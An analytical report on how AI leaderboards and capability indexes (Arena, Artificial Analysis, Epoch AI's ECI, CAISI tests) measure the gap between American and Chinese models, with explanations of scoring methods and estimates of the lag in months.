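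Llama 4 is the clearest case. In early April 2025, Meta's Maverick model jumped to second place, which puzzled users who did not find it that good, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a version that was tuned for conversation and unavailable to users. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. In March 2026, Stanford HAI still put Meta's best model at 1,335 points, 70 below the best American model of February 2025. This suggests that no released version of Llama 4 came near second place.

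Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received most of the data. They estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. They count models they class as fully open-source separately, at 8.9%, so their total for open models is 38.6%. That is close to the 40.9% of comparisons Arena reported when it objected to the paper, which it said had claimed 8.8%.

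"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to real voters. That is a good reason to distrust the size of the effect, but training on requests from Arena's users probably still helps a model answer more of them.

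The paper's other main criticism was that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Retiring models can make ratings less reliable because the ratings depend on comparisons through shared opponents, and each removal leaves fewer of them. Of the quietly removed models, 64% were open-weight or open-source. Since many leading Chinese developers release their weights, these practices probably hurt them more than they hurt OpenAI or Google.

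Both sides had something at stake. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and they disclose this. Arena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, at least twice as many as for labs like xAI or OpenAI. Arena sells private evaluations to the labs it ranks, as Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out.

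Arena has since tightened its rules. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model it first tested in private as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a lab that wants a public score shortly before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

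However, Arena did not adopt the two changes that would have limited private testing most. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions a lab can test, for example at three at a time. Labs may still test several versions privately and withdraw any whose scores they don't like. The new rules deal fairly well with lucky scores and with what Meta did, but a lab can still tune a model to please voters, as long as it then releases that model.

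### Leaked tests, extra effort and flattering reports

Questions from fixed benchmarks can leak into the training data of new models unless they are held out. Stanford HAI reports that critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test material, which the company denied. Arena is less exposed because its users keep writing new requests. Artificial Analysis uses held-out benchmarks for part of its Index, but marks two of its tests, worth 15% of the total, as not private.

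Some test questions are faulty. According to Stanford HAI, reviewers found that 2% of questions were invalid on one mathematics test and 42% on another, GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The true share on GSM8K is probably much lower, because the report's chart labels the figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share among the 50 questions that a screening method rated most suspicious, not among the whole test.

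Rankings also depend on the effort setting that most new models have, which controls how much reasoning text they produce while working out an answer. On 31 May, in lmlearning.cn's copy of the Intelligence Index, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 57 at medium effort, 59 at high and 60 at the setting above that. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max also scored 57. OpenAI was therefore either level with Alibaba or three points ahead, depending on a setting that customers choose, usually with cost in mind.

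Running a model at higher effort helps more on some tasks than others. In the Arena tables for the week ending 2 August, which ifeng published, Claude Opus 5 scored about the same on general requests at high and maximum effort, with 1,492 and 1,490 points. In front-end programming, maximum effort raised its score from 1,669 to 1,705. Leaderboards that list a model only at its highest setting show what it can do regardless of cost. That is the right measure of the frontier, but most people use something cheaper. Since June, Artificial Analysis has published the average cost, time and amount of output per task alongside its scores.

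Developers' own figures are less reliable than either kind of leaderboard. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research programme SPAR, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' figures were on average 5.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). American and Chinese developers' figures exceeded the independent results by similar amounts, with no statistically significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.29), though a comparison of so few scores could have missed a modest difference. SPAR tracks 447 models and 291 benchmarks, so it could check only about 0.15% of the possible combinations. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that Chinese labs are unusually dishonest about their scores.

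### A gap of 1.4%, 3% or 45%

SPAR also measured the gap between the two countries' best models in several ways, using data up to 20 March 2026. The gap ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending only on the measure used.

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, measures the American lead over China with LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and other tasks. It reported in July that the lead had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months before falling to 9% in May and 6% in June, figures repeated in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October it put the gap at 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's model and 83.4 for Anthropic's best.

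These percentages mean more than Stanford HAI's, because a zero on a test like LiveBench means the model earned no points. But when both models score above 80, even a real difference in ability looks small as a share of the total. DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 of 100 possible points and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more. On the harder tests in the October version of the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek's best model scored 32 to the leader's 58, or 45% lower. The two results came out within four weeks of each other.

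Comparing only each country's best model also makes the trend volatile, since one release can halve the gap. V4.1 Flash was sixth on LiveBench, and Chinese models held three of the top 15 places. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the October report, warned that such rankings change.

### Why Arena and the Index disagreed in November

In the week of 16–22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh in Arena's overall table with 1,503 points, 24 fewer than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The two scores' ranges don't overlap (the margins of error are ±9 and ±10), so voters probably preferred Gemini, though only about 53% of the time. More surprisingly, Fable 5.2 was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Kimi K3 was 22nd, ahead of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 29th.

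Arena's voters may have had little chance to notice nine months of progress. When Arena sorted its users' requests in November 2025, it classed only about a third as hard and 5.5% as expert-level. An older model may already write a recipe or a polite email about as well as anyone could want, in which case the vote depends on tone or layout. Capability indexes such as the Intelligence Index and Epoch AI's ECI do not depend on what users happen to ask.

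Arena's specialised tables support this explanation, because its users also put Fable 5.2 first on harder work. Fable 5.2 scored 1,824 points in front-end programming, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,769. It also led by a wide margin on the table for agents, which Arena bases partly on user behaviour, such as whether people download the finished file or have to ask again. The test-based indexes are better evidence of which model is most capable than Arena's overall table.

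A model's Arena rank can also fall when its score hasn't changed. Kimi K3 had 1,488 points and ranked 16th in mid-October (杨, 2026, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*). Five weeks later it still had 1,488 points but ranked 22nd, because newer models had entered above it.

### What leaderboards are good for, and who relies on them

Leaderboards remain the best public evidence on most models. They cover dozens of developers under common rules, often within days of a release, and they remove the roughly 5 points that developers tend to add to their own scores. Arena also shows what ordinary people like, which no fixed test can do, and it has published the code that calculates its ratings. Smith, Ermis and colleagues, who are critics of Arena, still write in slides for a talk on their paper that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is done right.

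Leaderboard numbers mislead when people quote them without their explanation. Business Today cited Stanford HAI's 2.7% when it reported that a gap American policymakers had counted on as a "strategic buffer" had effectively closed. China Daily cited both the 2.7% and Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% in the same article. The two figures are seven months apart and measure different things. Their similarity is a coincidence, but citing them together makes them seem to confirm each other.

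Investors get these numbers too. Lea argued from the 3% gap that American technological leadership may not last and that Chinese companies will win more of the market, though he cautioned that a high score does not guarantee profits. The stakes are higher for governments, because a small gap can be used to argue that chip controls have failed or that they should be stricter. SPAR warns that export controls based on a specific estimate of the gap could have unintended consequences, since the evidence does not support confident claims in either direction.

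## How many months behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI's long-run average is seven months. CAISI estimated eight months for a DeepSeek model in April 2026. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. Much of this spread comes from differences in how analysts turn test scores into dates.

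### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders reached the capability the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the capability the leaders have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that people who quote a single number usually mean the backward-looking gap. Measuring it requires only past results, while the forward-looking gap has to be forecast and depends on future chips, talent and research.

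If both sides improve at steady rates, the two gaps are easy to calculate. Say the leader is d points ahead on some scale:

- backward-looking gap = d / (points the leader gains per year)
- forward-looking gap = d / (points the follower gains per year)

A leader who is 8 points ahead and gains 14 points a year was at the follower's current level about 7 months ago. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need nearly 10 months to reach the leader's current level. These two measures of the lag are equal only when both sides improve at the same rate.

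The same lead in points also equals fewer months when the frontier advances faster. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by about 6 points a year on its ECI scale with older kinds of model, and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. An 8-point lead equals 16 months at the old pace and 7 at the new one. A gap that shrinks in months therefore doesn't prove that the followers are catching up, because the leaders may have sped up.

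### One scale for many tests

Single benchmarks don't last long enough to measure a gap over several years. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts their useful life at one to three years, after which the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer tell them apart. The ECI solves this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale.

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ on the same scale. The chance that the model answers correctly is

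p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. Its success rate rises to 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above, and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. Arena uses a curve of the same shape for votes, with an opposing model in place of the question.

Analysts have only the test scores, so they look for the model capabilities and test difficulties that best fit all the scores. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, and all the questions within each test are equally difficult. The hard test is then 2 units more difficult than the easy one. Model Y has taken only the hard test and scores 50%, so it is 2 units above X. Model Z has taken only the easy test and scores 27%, so it is 1 unit below X. Y is therefore 3 units above Z, although they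 have no test in common. Longer chains of such comparisons can connect a model from 2023 to one from 2026 if enough models have taken more than one test.

The ECI works with a model's overall score on each benchmark, and it adds a slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A benchmark's difficulty here is the capability at which a model would score 50%. Epoch AI explains that on a benchmark with a steep slope, a little extra capability raises the score a lot, so models soon saturate it. A benchmark with a shallow slope separates models over a wider range of capability. To use invented slopes, a gain of 8 ECI points would lift a model from 50% to 69% if the slope were 0.1 per point, and from 50% to 92% if it were 0.3. Without slopes, the calculation would count the second jump as a much bigger advance than the first, although the gain in capability is the same.

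Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, and these two values fix the scale for every other score. As with Arena ratings, only differences between scores are meaningful.

scaling01 prefers the ECI to the Artificial Analysis Index for comparing countries, because nobody sets the weights by hand and the calculation takes the difficulty of each test into account. That is a real advantage, though Epoch AI still chooses which benchmarks go in. A single scale also assumes that capability is one thing. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds the index and gets four separate axes, among them scientific knowledge and the ability to act as an agent. A lab that is level on one axis and far behind on another gets a middling ECI score that describes neither.

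Scores also change as new results come in. Grok 4 narrowly set a record in July 2025, for example, but Epoch AI's September 2026 data put it 0.15 points behind OpenAI's o3. In November, Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The new version is sensitive to how it handles perfect scores, according to Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On the curve above, a perfect score would imply infinite capability, so the calculation has to replace 100% with a slightly lower number, and the choice of number affects the results. This matters most for the leading models, which get most of the perfect scores.

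### Five answers for one model

Even when everyone agrees on the scores, the gap in months depends on the rule for matching them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149.2 in the preview version of 24 April 2026. No American record-setter has exactly that score. OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, is at 147.5, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.0. Applying different rules to the scores that Epoch AI published in September gives these results:

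| Rule | American date it points to | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest record below V4-Pro (o3-pro) | 10 June 2025 | 10.4 months |
| Trend line through the American records | about 16 July 2025 | 9.3 months |
| Straight line between o3-pro and GPT-5 | about 20 July 2025 | 9.1 months |
| Nearest record above V4-Pro (GPT-5) | 7 August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Last day before the American leader was over 1 point better | 6 October 2025 | 6.6 months |

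Matching V4-Pro to o3-pro, the model below it, overstates the gap because V4-Pro is better, while matching it to the model above understates the gap. scaling01 prefers trend lines, which treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing. But someone has to choose the shape of the line, and a smooth line hides sudden jumps.

The last rule gives a much shorter gap because it counts from the date the American leader clearly passed V4-Pro, not the date it first matched V4-Pro. GPT-5 was within a point of V4-Pro, which counts as equal, so the gap is measured from OpenAI's release of GPT-5 Pro, which is 1.05 points ahead of V4-Pro. If GPT-5 Pro had scored a tenth of a point less, it would have counted as equal too, and the gap would have dropped to 5.2 months. A difference of a month or two between published estimates is therefore weak evidence that the gap has changed.

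### Seven months on average

Epoch AI's best-known figure uses the last rule in the table. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within 1 point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States, although Epoch AI also lists Google DeepMind's models under the United Kingdom.

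American labs have kept that record since. Of the 13 models in the September data that raised the frontier after September 2024, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. The two later record-holders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are also American.

Epoch AI measures the gap daily, so it grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. Calculated by the same rule from the September scores, the gap fell overnight from 7.6 months to 5.7 when Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026. Articles about the gap tend to appear just after such a release, when the gap is smallest.

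For older models, the forward-looking gap can be measured instead of forecast, by checking how long a Chinese lab took to pass them. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show this time for every American record from September 2024 that a Chinese model had passed by 1 September 2026.

| American record | Released | First Chinese model with a higher score | Released | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (136.6) | Sept 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | Jan 2025 | 4.3 months |
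| o1 (142.7) | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | July 2025 | 7.2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | July 2025 | 3.8 months |
| o3 (147.1) | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | Jan 2026 | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro (147.5) | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | Jan 2026 | 7.6 months |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | April 2026 | 6.0 months |
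| Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | May 2026 | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | July 2026 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | July 2026 | 5.3 months |

The average wait is 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's seven. Some of the individual waits are uncertain because the Chinese model won by a tiny margin. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, passed Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.14 points. The evidence that the gap is shrinking is weak. The waits seem to get shorter after the middle of 2025, but the table leaves out three American models that no Chinese model had passed by September, including GPT-5.4 Pro, which was six months old by then. Four Chinese labs built the models that caught up, so the lag doesn't depend on one company.

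### Why 8 points came to four months

A second series compares open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about as much. An earlier estimate put the open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

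The four-month estimate for open models does not show that the Chinese gap has shrunk from seven months, because the two series use different rules and cover different models. Nearly all leading Chinese models have been open, but the open group also includes American models such as Meta's Llama.

At 14 points a year, 8 points should take about 6.9 months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats ties in this series. It recalculates all the scores many times on randomly resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats an older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. So an open model that is probably a little worse than the older leader can still count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher than the older leader's, the average gap grew from four months to six.

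Most of the remaining month comes from how quickly the leading models have improved. The frontier rose by 11.7 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16.5 points a year. That is faster than the long-run trend, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes 5.8 months.

The tie rule makes sense for asking whether an open model might already be as good as a given closed one, but six months is the better estimate of how far behind open models probably are. Epoch AI says even its own method may understate the gap, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models.

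### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4-Pro

The most detailed government estimate comes from CAISI, which tested the preview of V4-Pro in April 2026. CAISI used nine benchmarks from five domains and compared the model with three American ones:

| Benchmark | Domain and tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber: hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) | 32% |
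| SWE-Bench Verified | Software: fixing real projects | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench | Software: moving tools to another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | Science: olympiad and research-style problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science: graduate-level questions | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning: puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
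| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics: competition problems | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics: competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics: competition problems | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI calculates the overall scores with the simplest form of item response theory, which has no slope parameters. It treats every task as an exam question and puts the results on a scale like Arena's, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10.

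GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4-Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds would be 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a task that V4-Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. Given the margins of error, the true multiple is probably between 11 and 18.

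GPT-5.5's lead looks smaller in the raw results. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, scoring 79% against 46% means only about four times the odds of success, while the multiple of 14 applies to the odds on a single task. The benchmark mixes tasks of many difficulties, and both models solve the easiest and fail the hardest, which brings their average scores closer together.

To convert points to months, CAISI identified the American model that V4-Pro most resembled, GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also charted trend lines through each country's best models, which showed the United States ahead by about eight months. The chart was based on 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

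DeepSeek's own results suggest a much smaller gap. On the tests in its technical report, V4-Pro is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests, but they don't seem to disagree much about the scores themselves, since CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond. In CAISI's own table, V4-Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks (FrontierScience and all three mathematics competitions).

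CAISI's larger gap comes mostly from three benchmarks. V4-Pro is more than 30 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the hacking exercises, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and within 7 points on the other six. CAISI weights each domain equally and splits that weight evenly among the domain's benchmarks. The hacking exercises and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only benchmark in their domain, so these three tests make up half of the total weight. V4-Pro is much closer to the frontier on the mathematics and science benchmarks, though several of those are so nearly saturated that they can hardly show a lead.

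### Can a government judge its rival's models fairly?

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in how far behind Chinese models are judged to be. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. Based on this finding, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced when the evaluation was published that "American AI dominates". In December, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

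CAISI doesn't seem to have settled on its findings in advance. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found that V4-Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also ran V4-Pro with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop tests on which DeepSeek did well, although it could still have started with tests that it expected to favour American models.

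Private tests stay out of models' training data, but outsiders can't inspect them. CAISI built PortBench and had not yet published a detailed description of it when it released the results. But V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by a similar margin on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles come from an outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. The gap is 33 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 34 on PortBench. Huxiu, a Chinese publication, also attributes part of this autumn's wider gap on the Intelligence Index to the greater weight given to private questions.

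Another possible source of bias is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. CAISI gave every model the same basic version and the same limits on how much text it could process. This keeps the comparison even, but a model may do better with software that suits it. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. The problem mostly affects agent tasks such as PortBench and the hacking exercises.

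The best support for CAISI's result comes from outside the US government. Epoch AI, using a different mix of tests, scores V4-Pro at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0, so it matches V4-Pro with the same American model as CAISI does. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which looked only at hacking, placed V4-Pro between GPT-5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's figure of two months therefore looks much too low for general capability.

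Eight months may still be slightly too long for China as a whole. V4-Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, but four other Chinese models scored higher on the ECI that April. Two Alibaba models led it by only about a tenth of a point, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (151.0) and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (150.9) had narrowly passed GPT-5 Pro, which was then about six months old. The margins of error overlap, so V4-Pro may have been just as good, but six to eight months is a fairer estimate of the best Chinese model's lag in April than eight alone.

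CAISI has since tested Kimi K3, and its report includes results on hacking and a preliminary comparison of the two countries' best models on overall capability. DeepSeek released the full version of V4-Pro in August. It scores 155.2 on Epoch AI's scale, 6 points more than the preview that CAISI tested.

### The gap in November 2026

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November, 5 points above the previous record. The long-run trend implied a score of about 168, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. In the data Epoch AI collected on 1 September, the highest-scoring Chinese models are Kimi K3 (157.3), Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max (156.4) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro (155.2).

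That leaves a difference of almost 17 points. It probably overstates the current gap, because Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax have all released newer flagship models since September. The November change in statistical method adds perhaps another point of uncertainty.

Measured in months, the backward-looking gap looks ordinary. The American frontier passed Kimi K3's level on 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, so the gap was about eight months on the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2, under Epoch AI's rule for comparing countries. If one of the newer Chinese models scores even a quarter of a point higher than Kimi K3, the gap on that day falls to 6.6 months.

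Fable 5.2 changed neither figure, because the backward-looking gap depends on when the leaders passed the follower's level, not on how far ahead they moved afterwards. The jump affects only the forward-looking gap. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, a Chinese lab starting from Kimi K3's score would need about 14 months to reach 174, twice the usual wait.

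## Do different labs lead at different kinds of work?

The seven-month lag is an average, and it varies widely between kinds of work. Even the leading American labs have different strengths. In late November, OpenAI had no model in Arena's top ten for general requests but four in the top ten for front-end programming, according to ifeng.

Chinese labs have led or tied on at least four kinds of work since the start of 2026: front-end programming, code for graphics chips, video, and open-weight models. By late November, they clearly still led only in open-weight models. The table gives Arena's standings for 23–29 November, except for the video row, which is from the first half of the month.

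| Kind of work | First place | Best Chinese model | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) | Moonshot's Kimi K3 (1,488) | 22nd |
| Front-end programming | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (1,822) | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max (1,752) | 9th |
| Tasks for agents | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (27.4%) | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max (7.3%) | 18th |
| Video | Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 | 6th |

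Arena scores agents by "net improvement", a percentage, so those figures are on a different scale from the ratings in the rows above.

### Web pages and code for chips

Kimi K3 ranked first in front-end programming in the week of 13–19 July, according to the Chinese news portal Sina's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), and stayed there for about two weeks at most. In the week to 2 August it was second with 1,676 points, and ifeng reported Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in fourth place with 1,668. A revised Qwen3.8-Max also entered in fourth place in early September, according to ifeng. By 9–15 November the highest-ranked Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 12th place, according to the finance site JRJ's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Qwen4-Max then entered in ninth place.

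Kimi K3's score fell slightly, from 1,679 in July to 1,658 in late November, while the top score rose by 143 points. Under Arena's formula, voters would now choose Fable 5.2 over Kimi K3 about 72% of the time, and over Qwen4-Max about 60% of the time.

Alibaba's position is better than ninth place suggests. Qwen4-Max's score has a margin of error of ±16 points, which puts it level with Google's best model (1,769 ±15) and OpenAI's, GPT-6 Astra (1,764 ±8). Only Anthropic is clearly ahead. GPT-6 Astra was already available in early September, so Alibaba matched it about two and a half months later, compared with the usual lag of seven months.

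Kimi K3 also reached the top in writing GPU kernels, the short programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on graphics chips. An efficient kernel gets more work out of the same chip, which makes experiments cheaper. On KernelBench, a benchmark of this skill, scaling01 put Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched 37 days earlier. The comparison dates from just after Kimi K3's launch, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several stronger models since. It is therefore decent evidence that a Chinese lab drew level in July, but poor evidence of how the labs compare in December.

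### Video

Chinese companies led most clearly in video. On 12 May, Arena (2026) ranked ByteDance first in text-to-video with 1,457 points, a team at Alibaba second with 1,435 and Google third with 1,372. ByteDance's 85-point lead over Google means that voters would prefer its clips to Google's about 62% of the time.

A separate set of blind votes gave a similar result. In June, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse tied for first on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* with 1,211 points each, ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 with 1,094. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* explains that Seedance 2.0 generates sound together with the picture and produces a sequence of shots in one pass, which helps keep characters and scenes consistent. The article also describes OpenAI as retreating from video, which left ByteDance with one fewer strong rival.

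Google took the lead in AI video when its Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash came out on 5 November and went straight to the top of both of Arena's video tables, according to Wei (2026), in *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. In the table for 9–15 November, JRJ put Seedance 2.0 sixth, the newer Seedance 2.5 seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth. Wan 3.0 had entered the top three two months earlier.

Votes on short clips may undervalue Seedance 2.5. It can produce 30 seconds of video at a time and work from up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Google's model generates 15 seconds, according to its launch post, Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Someone making an advertisement may care more about these limits than about which of two clips voters prefer.

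Several Chinese companies make strong video generators. Wei's trial compared four, each from a different Chinese company. One of them, Kling, had just raised money at a valuation of about $18 billion, more than the stock market value of its parent company, Kuaishou. Chinese developers are weaker in still images. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 was the highest Chinese entry on Arena in late November, in 11th place, whereas an earlier version had been sixth in early August.

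### Open-weight models

Chinese labs have led in open-weight models for about two years. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the best open model from each region on Arena and found that China passed the United States in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. The Chinese lead then grew until at least January 2026. Artificial Analysis's scores also show China overtaking the United States in late 2024.

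Lambert and Brand added 59.2 points to every score from before 19 May 2025 because Arena changed its method that day. The adjustment doesn't affect the date of the crossover, since it applies equally to the American and Chinese models of December 2024. They also never let a region's line fall, even when its best model lost a few points, so the chart can't show a small decline.

The lead in popularity came later and grew much larger. Cumulative downloads of Chinese open models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, overtook those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. In February 2026, people who adapted an open model for their own purposes started from a Qwen model 69% of the time. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce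 a large lead in use, because people who want an open model tend to pick the best one.

Download counts are weak evidence about the frontier, though. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, account for about three quarters of downloads. Automated systems also download the same files repeatedly, while a company that installs a model once and uses it for a year counts once. Results for large models are more mixed. When Lambert and Brand compared models with others of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek's V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected.

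Chinese developers still led in the quality of downloadable models in late October, when DeepSeek and Z.ai had the two best on the Intelligence Index. But Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, so the best Chinese model for front-end programming is no longer open. American competition may also be returning. In late November, Inkling 2 Small, a small model from Thinking Machines, entered Arena's front-end table with 1,642 points, 16 behind Kimi K3.

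### Hacking

The best-documented weakness of Chinese models is hacking. The main evidence is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a test that the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) published a week after Kimi K3's launch.

ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, an attack that lets the intruder run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41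 tasks.

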